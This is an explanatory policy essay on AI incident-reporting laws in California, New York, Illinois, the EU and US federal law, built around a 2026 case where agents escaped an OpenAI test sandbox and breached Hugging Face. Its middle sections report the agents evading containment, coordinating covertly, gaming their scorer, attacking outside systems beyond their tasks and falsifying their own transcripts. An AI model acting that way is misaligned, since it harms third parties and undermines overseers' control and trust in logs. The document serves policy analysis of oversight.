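# Which AI incidents should be reported to governments

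## What AI developers must report now, and the breach that tested the rules

AI incident reporting means telling a public authority when an AI system has caused harm or come close to causing it. The argument for making it compulsory is that the companies building the most capable systems know far more about them than any government does, and have obvious reasons to keep their failures to themselves. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report certain events. The European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty.

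Each of these laws has to define which events developers must report. If the law covers only deaths and enormous losses, officials will receive few reports, all of them after the damage. Requiring a report for every oddity in a test run would fill developers' time with paperwork and make the important reports hard for officials to find. The American state laws mostly require reports only after injury or very large damage.

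An incident in July 2026 tested that choice. AI agents (programs built on a language model that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A California emergency official later told legislators that the event fell below the reporting threshold.

### What a reporting duty consists of

A reporting duty has six parts: who must report, what triggers a report, who receives it, when it is due, what it contains, and what happens to a company that doesn't report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly called SB 53, is one example. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

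SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report any "critical safety incident", a term the law defines, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have extra duties. Developers must report within 15 days of discovering an incident, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and the report needs little more than the date and a short summary. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties in court from large developers that fail to comply, up to $1 million per violation according to the law firm O'Melveny. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly (2025) called this "a very light-touch approach".

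The trigger matters more than the other five parts because they apply only once it is met. If a developer decides that an event falls outside the definition, it doesn't send a report, and the emergency office may never learn about the event.

Developers file incident reports with California confidentially, so the public may not hear about them. The law also contains a separate duty about internal use, which means a developer's own use of a model, including training and testing, whether or not the public has access to it. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page lists periodic summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use alongside critical safety incidents. Developers submit these summaries on a schedule to describe what they think could happen, rather than incidents that have already occurred.

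Safety specialists define an incident strictly, as an event that has caused harm. A hazard is a condition that could cause harm, such as an unrepaired flaw in the software that separates a test environment from the internet. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm or a loss of control but did not. This would happen if an agent found the flaw and got out, but an engineer shut it down before it reached anyone else's computers. Legislators do not always follow this usage. One kind of "critical safety incident" in the state laws can occur without any harm, so specialists would call it a near miss.

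### The breach of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers publish and download AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was and had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

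OpenAI's August 2026 report, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, gives the fullest account. The company had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the filters that stop its public products from hacking, and it relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the agents off the internet. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers with safeguards in place. The other, which drove most of the attack, was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working in groups.

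On 8 July, agents left the test environment through a weakness in software that OpenAI hosted for them and reached the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its real users. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, gained full control of at least one production machine, took working credentials, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts and applications belonging to customers of two other companies. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Nobody was physically injured, and Arnold and Llerena's legal analysis describes the monetary harm as limited.

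Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, conducted a second investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an improvised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

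According to METR, many agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks and looked for a general way to trick the program that scored them. That search led to the attack on Hugging Face, which seemed to METR to aim mostly at learning how the scorer worked. Early press accounts differed slightly, saying that the agents were stealing the answers to their test. No human told the agents to do any of this, and some joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

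OpenAI was slow to see what was happening. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July pointed to odd activity inside OpenAI's research network, and on 20 July investigators there found credentials matching those Hugging Face had lost. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day, began to contain the agents, and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal model.

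There had been earlier signs. In May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI repaired what it had found and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July, one day before the agents got out again. It later judged that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". From outside, the takeover of the internal service in June and early July looks like a clear example of a near miss, since containment had failed without yet producing a victim, and a worse failure followed within days.

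Neither account is complete. OpenAI investigated itself, though it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. The METR team took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the work, spent only six days on the premises, and relied heavily on AI tools that it calls "often-unreliable" to review some 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI set the dates the team could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information. The team did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its repairs. So the outside evidence is good on what the agents did but includes little about what the company knew and when, which is a large part of what a regulator would want to know.

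### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Within days of the disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined whether any state law required OpenAI to report the breach. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, they say that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all define "critical safety incident" identically. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so for now its definition matters mainly as a sign of what is coming. The shared definition has four categories.

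| Category | What must have happened | Actual harm required? | Does the July breach fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone without authority gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results | Yes | No |
| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Yes | No |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results | Yes | No, because nobody suffered injury |
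| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No | Open to argument |

SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

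The harm conditions have odd results. If a thief copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would owe California no report under the weights category unless someone was hurt as a result. The same would be true if a developer lost control of a model for a week. Arnold and Llerena object that a government would learn little from a law of this kind, since mass casualties seldom go unnoticed. Their objection is strongest for the catastrophe category. Outsiders might well not recognise that a stolen or runaway model had caused a single injury, so a report would add information in that case, though only after the injury had happened.

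Press summaries of SB 53 have tended to leave out the deception category. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and the materialisation of a catastrophic risk, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes it in much the same way. The omission matters little for most purposes, but it matters for the Hugging Face breach because deception is the only category under which OpenAI might have had to report it.

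### The breach under the deception category

An incident falls into the category only if it meets every element. Arnold and Llerena assessed the elements separately in July, before the detailed investigations were published, and later evidence changes the answer on at least one.

The **deception** condition requires that the model use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. In July it looked doubtful that the agents had met this condition. They had bypassed restrictions, but that does not necessarily involve deception, and Arnold and Llerena noted that public reporting did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they did.

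A month later, METR's investigators found that agents had extensively researched how to falsify, edit or delete the transcripts of their own work, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read those transcripts and disqualify them. Some found a way to make the transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained such falsifications, all small in scale.

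OpenAI's own staff would read the transcript to find out what an agent had been doing, so an agent that falsifies it for an automated grader falsifies it for them too. A developer's lawyer could still argue that the agents meant to fool the grader, and that a grader is neither a control nor a monitor, but this argument is weak because the staff rely on the same transcript. A harder problem is that "deceptive" seems to imply an intention, and people disagree about whether and how a model can have one. A statute that tested for a false transcript, rather than for deception, would avoid that dispute.

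**The evaluation exception.** The category excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Developers provoke models into lying or escaping to learn whether they will, and a law that required them to report every time a model did so would penalize them for testing.

SB 53's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception category, and only to tests designed to bring out the behaviour in question. KQED therefore overstated it in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. ExploitGym measures whether a model can break into a target program inside a controlled environment. OpenAI had not designed it to find out whether agents would falsify their records, let alone attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena considered the requirement that the behaviour arise outside a test designed to elicit it "arguably met". That seems,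 if anything, cautious given the facts published since, and OpenAI itself describes the agents' actions as unintended. The company's best argument would be that a hacking test with the safeguards off is bound to elicit the subversion of controls. But if a test of one dangerous skill excused every other kind of misbehaviour during it, the exception would cover most of what happens inside a developer's laboratory.

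**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** A claim that the breach was reportable most likely fails on this requirement. The deception must occur in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and a breach with no injuries and modest losses falls far short of 50 casualties or a billion dollars. Arnold and Llerena add that autonomous hacking ability does increase the harm a model might do, but so do most improvements in AI models, and legislators are unlikely to have meant to include all of those.

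There is a case that the breach met SB 53's clause on materially increased catastrophic risk. It matches two of the kinds of conduct listed in the law's definition of catastrophic risk: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evasion of the developer's control. It fell short of the scale in that definition, but the clause requires only evidence of increased risk, not that a catastrophe has begun. Seven hundred agents cooperating in an attack that nobody ordered is arguably such evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the event a "warning shot" for the world and evidence that capable agents, without proper safeguards, can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. After saying this publicly, OpenAI would have some trouble arguing that the event showed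 no material increase in risk.

However, the agents ran without the safeguards in customers' versions, and OpenAI maintains that its production guardrails would have flagged the activity. The breach is therefore weaker evidence of how dangerous the released product is than it first appears. The clause does not specify whether the released product is what should be assessed. It also gives no baseline for "increased", which could mean compared with last year's models, with what the developer had assumed, or with the same model running with safeguards. These baselines can give different answers.

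The timing makes these problems worse. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July. If that counts as the date of discovery, the 15-day deadline fell on 4 August. METR's team first visited the premises on the evening of 29 July, asked for more data, and published on 26 August. The developer would have had to decide whether its models had deceived it, and whether the deception demonstrated catastrophic risk, about three weeks before outside evidence on either point was public. Arnold and Llerena object that a report exists to produce such information, so a law should not make reporting depend on already having it. They propose that governments choose which events must be reported by how much a report would change what officials and the public believe about risk.

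### What California officials concluded

On 10 August, the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. In Mission Local's account, neither said which element was missing. Snow testified 16 days before METR published its findings on falsified transcripts.

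His view carries weight because his office receives the reports, but it is not a court ruling, and the Attorney General, who enforces the law, could in principle disagree. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Politico reached the same conclusion as Snow and added that the breach also fell outside the state's enforcement rules.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that when SB 53 passed, it was "no secret" that no frontier company's models had reached the level of danger that would require a report, and that it remained unclear whether anyone was complying. If the emergency office received no reports, nobody could tell from that alone whether nothing serious had happened, serious incidents had fallen below the threshold, or companies were ignoring the law.

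Later disclosures make the second possibility look likely. Anthropic and Meta reported that their own agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Reuters tied OpenAI agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local noted that SB 53 did not cover those events either. In November the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. The count is OpenAI's own, the events surely varied a great deal, and no court has ruled on any of the allegations. Still, if the number is even roughly right, one company lost control of its agents dozens of times, and the state's chief lawyer learned of it through an investigation. The suit's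 two claims rest on unfair competition and public nuisance law, both much older than AI.

State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local he believes that SB 1047, his earlier and stricter bill, would have covered the breach. Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024, and Wiener then wrote SB 53 as a compromise. SB 1047 might have covered the breach, since its definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously in ways that no user had requested, and it required no injury. But it applied only where the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection that it can raise under SB 53. Newsom's office answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

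### The European definition

The EU AI Act also defines incidents by the harm they cause, but it covers more types of harm. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death, serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's nearest equivalent to frontier developers, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

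The Act's definition covers much that the American state laws leave out. Serious property damage counts even if it amounts to less than a billion dollars and no one is injured. So does a violation of rights, which could include the right to protection of personal data. But the definition has no counterpart to the deception category, so a near miss does not qualify.

It is unclear whether the Hugging Face breach meets this definition. Nobody died, and a platform for sharing AI models is not obviously critical infrastructure. But the agents copied private data and code, which could count as serious harm to property, or as an infringement of data protection duties if the data concerned identifiable people. Article 2 is a further obstacle to requiring a report, because it exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. OpenAI never meant to release the internal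 model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but it played a smaller part in the attack.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a better fit. It is a voluntary document that OpenAI signed in 2025 and that companies can use to show compliance with the Act. Signatories commit to sending the AI Office an initial report when their model's involvement has led to a serious cybersecurity breach, and the Code explicitly mentions cyberattacks. A developer following this commitment would have had good reason to report the July breach to the AI Office, even if, as the emergency office believed, it did not have to report it to California. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the breach, but KQED, which relayed the remark, did not name the authorities. Under the Act's timetable,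 the Commission could not enforce these duties against providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, after the breach.

### The position in US federal law

As of 16 September, no federal statute required AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models, according to the Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Existing general rules apply to an AI incident only when it resembles another kind of event that they cover.

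Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. That test concerns the company's finances, so it might not cover an AI system's escape, even a serious one. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and federal statutes add similar duties for industries such as healthcare and finance. These duties generally fall on the company that suffers the breach. In July that was Hugging Face, so any notice under these rules would have come from Hugging Face rather than the company whose agents caused the breach. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a developer that misrepresents the safety of its systems, which may discourage false statements but does not require the developer to disclose anything.

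The gap is widest for near misses. Merken and Scarcella found that developers may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour they discover in testing if there is no data breach, effect on investors, harm to consumers or industry-specific rule. One bill before Congress, which its sponsor called a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", would require reports of behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

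Federal guidance of October 2026 introduced the term "control incident" for an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The July breach closely fits that description, which does not require harm, though guidance is not a statute. The California Legislature has authorised the state's Office of Emergency Services to recognise a federal reporting standard in place of the state's own if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter.

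### Would California's November recommendations change the trigger?

OpenAI was among those who asked for a stronger law. In August it called for SB 53 to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It used the term for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This describes the Hugging Face breach almost exactly, and the word "could" would cover failed attempts. But the passage concerns monitoring and doesn't itself require developers to report anything to the state. It would also leave out cases where an agent took over its own developer's systems and went no further, as OpenAI's agents had done in the weeks before the breach.

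Newsom went further in an executive order of 18 September. He told state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including ways to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the list of reportable events, with the summer's hacks in mind. The state's Government Operations Agency responded with a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, produced in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* dates the report to 16 November, and Newsom presented it in Washington on 18 November.

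The recommendations would widen the trigger for reporting, but the governor's announcement doesn't say how far. The announcement, as it appears in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), proposes to "expand safety incident reporting" without offering a new definition. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists the same expansion and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days. A shorter deadline alone would have made no difference in July, because no report was required. Under the present wording, it might even do harm, because a developer would have two days to judge whether its model's deception demonstrated catastrophic risk.

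The proposed power to order an emergency shutdown of a model is a better clue to where the rules are heading. Officials could use it if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News. Yet SB 53 currently doesn't require even a short confidential notice of an actual loss of control unless someone has been hurt. It would be strange to enact the shutdown power without also changing that reporting trigger.

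None of this binds anyone until the Legislature acts, and members can propose bills from 7 December. Whoever drafts the new trigger must define "a range of loss-of-control incidents" in terms a developer can apply in the confused first days after an alert. Arnold and Llerena warn that "loss of control" is about as hard to define as "deception", and may not describe the Hugging Face breach. They would have either one trigger a report, but would not limit reporting to incidents that involve them.

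## Choosing incidents by what they teach

Arnold and Llerena propose that governments choose reportable events by how much officials and the public could learn from them. Under their proposal, a developer would report an agent's escape from a test environment even if it hurt nobody, because the escape is evidence that the environment was weaker than people thought. The harm categories in the state laws apply only after an injury.

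Definitions also differ outside the American statutes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that most policy definitions of an AI incident, including those of the EU AI Act and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, require harm to have already happened. Broader definitions also include events that could have caused harm. Arnold and Llerena are closer to the broader definitions, but their reason is what officials can learn from an incident. A near miss that almost killed people might teach officials very little if everyone already understands its cause.

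### The argument, premise by premise

Arnold and Llerena make the proposal in a few paragraphs of a short commentary, so a reader has to supply some of the steps.

The argument starts from a gap in knowledge, because developers train the models, run the tests and read the logs, and governments see little of this. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) calls the gap an "inherent information deficit between industry and government" and points out that early drafts of the EU AI Act did not address general-purpose models. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap to grow, since developers will probably be the first users of their own most capable models and may run them with fewer safeguards than customers get. Hardly anyone disputes that the gap exists, but developers can only report what they know, and OpenAI did not work out that its own agents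 were responsible for the July attack until a week after it ended.

The next claim is that incident reports exist to narrow this gap. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, takes a similar view of California's SB 53. It argues that the law produces evidence that eases an "evidence dilemma", in which officials who act early may lock in rules that don't work and officials who wait may leave society exposed. But reports have other uses. Kolt and colleagues also want reporting to push developers towards safer practices, and SB 53 has a 24-hour deadline so that somebody can act when people are in imminent danger. A trigger chosen only for the information it produces would serve those purposes only by chance.

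The third premise is that mass harm becomes known anyway, so a law that requires reports only after mass harm adds little. A disaster would become known, but its cause may not be as obvious. The public learned whose agent was behind the July intrusion five days after Hugging Face announced it. If a power grid failed or a disease spread, investigators might need far longer to find that an AI model had contributed, and the developer might be the only party able to tell them. Reports of catastrophes are therefore worth having, though they come too late to prevent the catastrophes they describe.

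Arnold and Llerena conclude that reporting requirements should depend on how much a piece of information would change what officials and the public understand about risk. They suggest requiring reports of information that is unexpected, that indicates advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and cyber, or that demonstrates a failure of safety or security. They would also require reports of model theft and loss of control, whether or not harm follows. They state that their conclusion assumes reports take little time and effort. A rule that gathered a lot of information could still not be worth having if every report took a month to write.

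### Putting a number on an update

Probability theory gives "update" an exact meaning. Suppose an official wants to know whether a developer's containment (the barriers that keep agents inside their test environments) is reliable. She puts the chance that it is unreliable at 10%. She also estimates a 50% chance that an agent would break out during a year of testing if the containment is unreliable, and a 5% chance if it is reliable. These numbers are invented. Then the developer reports a breach.

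Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her new belief:

P(unreliable, given a breach) = (0.50 × 0.10) ÷ (0.50 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.05 ÷ 0.095 ≈ 53%

The numerator is the probability that containment is unreliable and a breach occurs. The denominator adds the probability that containment is reliable and a breach occurs through bad luck. After a single report, she thinks containment is slightly more likely than not to be unreliable.

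There are two common ways to measure how big a piece of news this was, and they differ in a way that matters for reporting rules. **Surprisal**, which comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, is the negative base-2 logarithm of an event's probability, so it depends only on how improbable the event was. The official gave a breach a 9.5% chance, so its surprisal is 3.4 bits. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit.

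The alternative is to compare her beliefs before and after. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, were studying where people look when they watch video, and they needed a definition of surprise that would fit any observer. They chose the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

divergence = sum over the hypotheses of: new probability × log₂(new probability ÷ old probability)

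For the official, the divergence is 0.526 × log₂(0.526 ÷ 0.10) + 0.474 × log₂(0.474 ÷ 0.90), or about 0.82 bits. If a report changes no beliefs, each ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the divergence is 0. The divergence is the measure that matches Arnold and Llerena's wording.

The breach lowers the official's confidence that containment worked from 90% to about 50%. The incident is informative even though it leaves her less certain, because she learned that a question she considered nearly closed is open.

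Officials can also value a reporting rule before anything has happened. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) measures what an experiment teaches relative to what the experimenter believed beforehand. The measure is the average divergence over all the results the experiment could have, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, the two possible results are a year with a breach and a year without one. A year without a breach lowers the official's belief that containment is unreliable from 10% to about 5.5%, a divergence of only 0.02 bits. The weighted average over both results is roughly 0.10 bits a year.

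A year without reports can reassure the official a little, but only if the developer would have had to report a breach. If the developer must report only incidents that cause injury, a year with no escapes and a year with several harmless ones look the same to her, so she can't learn anything about containment from the lack of reports.

### Rare events that teach nothing

Suppose now that a power failure wipes out the records of a test run, and that this happens once in a thousand years of testing whether or not containment is reliable. Its surprisal is almost 10 bits, about three times that of the breach. But when the official applies Bayes' rule, the two equal likelihoods cancel:

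(0.001 × 0.10) ÷ (0.001 × 0.10 + 0.001 × 0.90) = 10%

Her belief hasn't moved, so the divergence is zero. She may learn something about backup power from the event, but nothing about containment. Itti and Baldi warn that an alarm responding to improbable events will also flag an outlier that is equally improbable under both hypotheses, which they call a false positive. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* likewise distinguishes surprisal, which measures how predictable something is, from usefulness and relevance.

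A legislature using Arnold and Llerena's list should look for events that would be much more likely if safeguards were worse than officials believe. "Unexpected" is the first candidate on the list, but a rule requiring reports of anything unexpected would collect power failures along with breaches.

Unexpectedness should still have some place in the rule, because the calculation compares only the hypotheses that the official has thought of. Before July, she might have asked whether the sandbox was strong or weak without considering that hundreds of agents OpenAI meant to keep apart would find a way to coordinate. An event that is very improbable under all her hypotheses may not help her choose between them, but a sensible official would take it as a hint that her list was incomplete, which the formula doesn't account for. Very low probability is therefore a poor measure of what an event teaches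 about known questions, but it is a fair reason to check whether someone has missed a question.

### What the second and third reports add

Suppose the developer reports another breach the next year and a third the year after. The odds that containment is unreliable start at 1 to 9. The likelihoods stay the same, so each breach multiplies those odds by 10, the ratio of 50% to 5%, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio.

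| Report | Belief before | Belief after | Surprisal | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First breach | 10% | 53% | 3.40 bits | 0.82 bits |
| Second breach | 53% | 92% | 1.80 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Third breach | 92% | 99% | 1.11 bits | 0.08 bits |

The third breach is as serious as the first, and may do more damage, but by then the official is nearly sure of what it shows. Itti and Baldi observed the same pattern in vision, where a light that keeps blinking against a still background is surprising only for a moment. Arnold and Llerena expect some types of event to become less important to report once people understand them thoroughly, and they want agencies to be able to adjust the list of reportable events by regulation, without the legislature having to amend the statute each time.

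The table makes two assumptions that an agency should check before it drops anything from its list. One is that the breaches are separate evidence. If all three came through the same hole in the same software, the second and third would teach even less than the table shows. The other is that all the breaches bear on the same question. If the developer announces after the first breach that it has repaired its containment, a second breach is evidence about the repair, in which the official may have had a good deal of confidence. When OpenAI's agents got out again in July, a day after the company had made repairs and restarted its tests, the second failure taught more than it would have without the repairs.

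So an agency could reasonably stop requiring reports of a well-understood failure unless the failure recurs after a developer has claimed to have solved it.

### When a report changes a decision

Bits measure changes in belief, but a change in belief may not change what anyone does. In 1966, the engineer Ronald Howard set out a way to value information by its effect on decisions. Lecture notes for *ECE 307*, an undergraduate course on engineering decisions at the University of Illinois, give information a value of zero if the decision-maker would do the same thing without it, and a positive value if it leads her to a better choice.

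Suppose the official can order a precaution that costs $10 million and averts a $40 million loss if containment is unreliable, but is wasted if containment is reliable. At her starting belief of 10% that containment is unreliable, the precaution would save $4 million on average, so she doesn't order it. It becomes worthwhile once her belief passes 25%. The first report raises her belief to 53%, where the average saving is about $21 million, and ordering the precaution leaves her about $11 million better off on average. The second and third reports only make her more confident in a decision she has already made, so they have no value for that decision, even though the second carried more than half a bit of information.

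The same arithmetic gives the value of the reporting rule. Before anything has happened, there is a 9.5% chance of a breach report that would be worth 11 to her, so a year of the rule is worth about 1.05. Knowing for certain whether containment was reliable would be worth 3, so the rule provides about a third of the value of perfect knowledge. For this decision alone, the rule would not be worth running if its burden exceeded 1.05 a year.

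These values depend heavily on what the official can do. If she could also order a stricter measure that costs 30 and averts a separate loss of 40, she would use it only when the probability was above 75%, and the second report would then be the one that mattered. A report has no decision value for an official with no powers, unless she can pass it to someone who has them.

Arnold and Llerena use both ideas without separating them. Their criterion for the trigger is about understanding, which is Lindley's concern. He was interested in experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Elsewhere Arnold and Llerena write that information is only as valuable as the actions it informs, which is Howard's view. Lindley's idea is easier to use when drafting a statute, because nobody can list the decisions that officials will face in three years. Howard's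 is a useful check, because the law probably shouldn't require a type of report if nothing in it could change what officials do.

### The case for waiting until there is harm

The mathematics so far gives no reason against requiring reports of everything. In theory, information never has negative value, since a decision-maker can always ignore it. There is a strong case for harm triggers, but it rests on the practicalities of running a reporting system.

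Reporting criteria should first of all be clear, because a company that faces penalties for failing to report ought to be able to tell what it must report. Howard also proposed a test for clarity. A term is well defined if a clairvoyant who knows every past, present and future fact, but has no judgement, could say whether the event it describes occurred. She could say whether a person died, but not whether an event "would update the public's understanding of risk", because that takes judgement.

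The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) asks for definitions specific enough that companies can apply them consistently, tied to "concrete thresholds or harm categories". It argues that companies will read vague wording differently, so officials will not be able to compare their reports. The Forum is an industry body whose members, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, would have to file the reports. That is a reason to read its advice with some care, but its point about comparability is sound.

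Outsiders can also check harm, since an injured person may go to a hospital, a lawyer or a newspaper. They can't easily tell when a developer's staff looked at an odd event and decided it was nothing new. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert study that Governor Newsom requested, describes a related problem with an earlier New York rule on AI. Companies alone decided whether the rule applied to them, and "widespread null compliance" followed. An information trigger that relied on each developer's own sense of what was interesting could have the same result.

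Collecting more reports can teach an agency less, because its staff have limited time to read them. Suppose its analysts can properly study 50 reports a year. If a broad rule brings in 1,000 reports, of which 10 are important, and the analysts cannot tell which, they will study one important report every two years on average. If a narrow rule brings in 50 reports and misses two of the important ones, they can study the other eight. Bommasani and colleagues found that overly inclusive criteria had sometimes caused this problem for reporting systems in other fields. They recommend starting with "a tightly defined set of harms" and widening the criteria after periodic review.

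The Frontier Model Forum thinks companies should share information about most near misses and warning signs voluntarily. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and it reports that the first year led to concrete improvements in safety and security at member companies. It fears that a broad legal duty to report would make companies more cautious about what they share voluntarily.

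### Clear triggers that do not need an injury

The argument from clarity supports reporting events that people can observe, and harm is only one kind. "An agent reached the internet from an environment that the developer had set up without a connection" passes the clairvoyant test even if nobody was hurt. "The developer lost control of a model, and a death resulted" is harder to apply, since someone has to decide what counts as losing control and then trace the death to it. None of the three categories in the Forum's own sharing agreement requires harm to have happened, yet the Forum describes them as concrete and well defined.

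The Forum doesn't address one weakness of voluntary sharing, which is that a company has the least reason to share the events that reflect worst on it. Arnold and Llerena note that companies that disclose incidents currently attract more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. The Forum has so far tried out its scheme only among its members, and says it is still exploring sharing with governments. The scheme may well make the members' models safer, but it does little to help officials judge whether the members are being careful enough.

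Starting narrow and widening later is sensible in general, but it depends on having some reports to review. If the trigger is so high that almost nothing meets it, reviewers can't learn where it should be. California began to reconsider its trigger after company announcements revealed a breach that, by the state's own account, was not reportable. Bommasani and colleagues seem aware of this tension, since they write in the same chapter that the criteria should be broad enough to cover unforeseen risks.

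The problem of volume is harder to answer. These laws cover few companies, which helps, and an agency could ask for short notices and follow up only some of them. Aviation also suggests that the problem is manageable. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the international standard for air accident investigation, which requires investigators to look into near misses on a no-blame basis. But aviation authorities had decades to learn which near misses matter, and nobody yet knows how many events a year an AI trigger of this kind would produce. By Arnold and Llerena's standard, a broad rule that overwhelmed the receiving office would do worse than a narrow one.

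### Can anyone know what a report will teach before it arrives?

Arnold and Llerena criticise SB 53 for making a report depend on facts that only an investigation can establish, but their own criterion seems to have the same problem. On the day of an alert, a developer doesn't know what officials believe, so it can't work out how much a report would change their beliefs. Its lawyers could also argue, sincerely or not, that the event only confirmed what everybody already knew.

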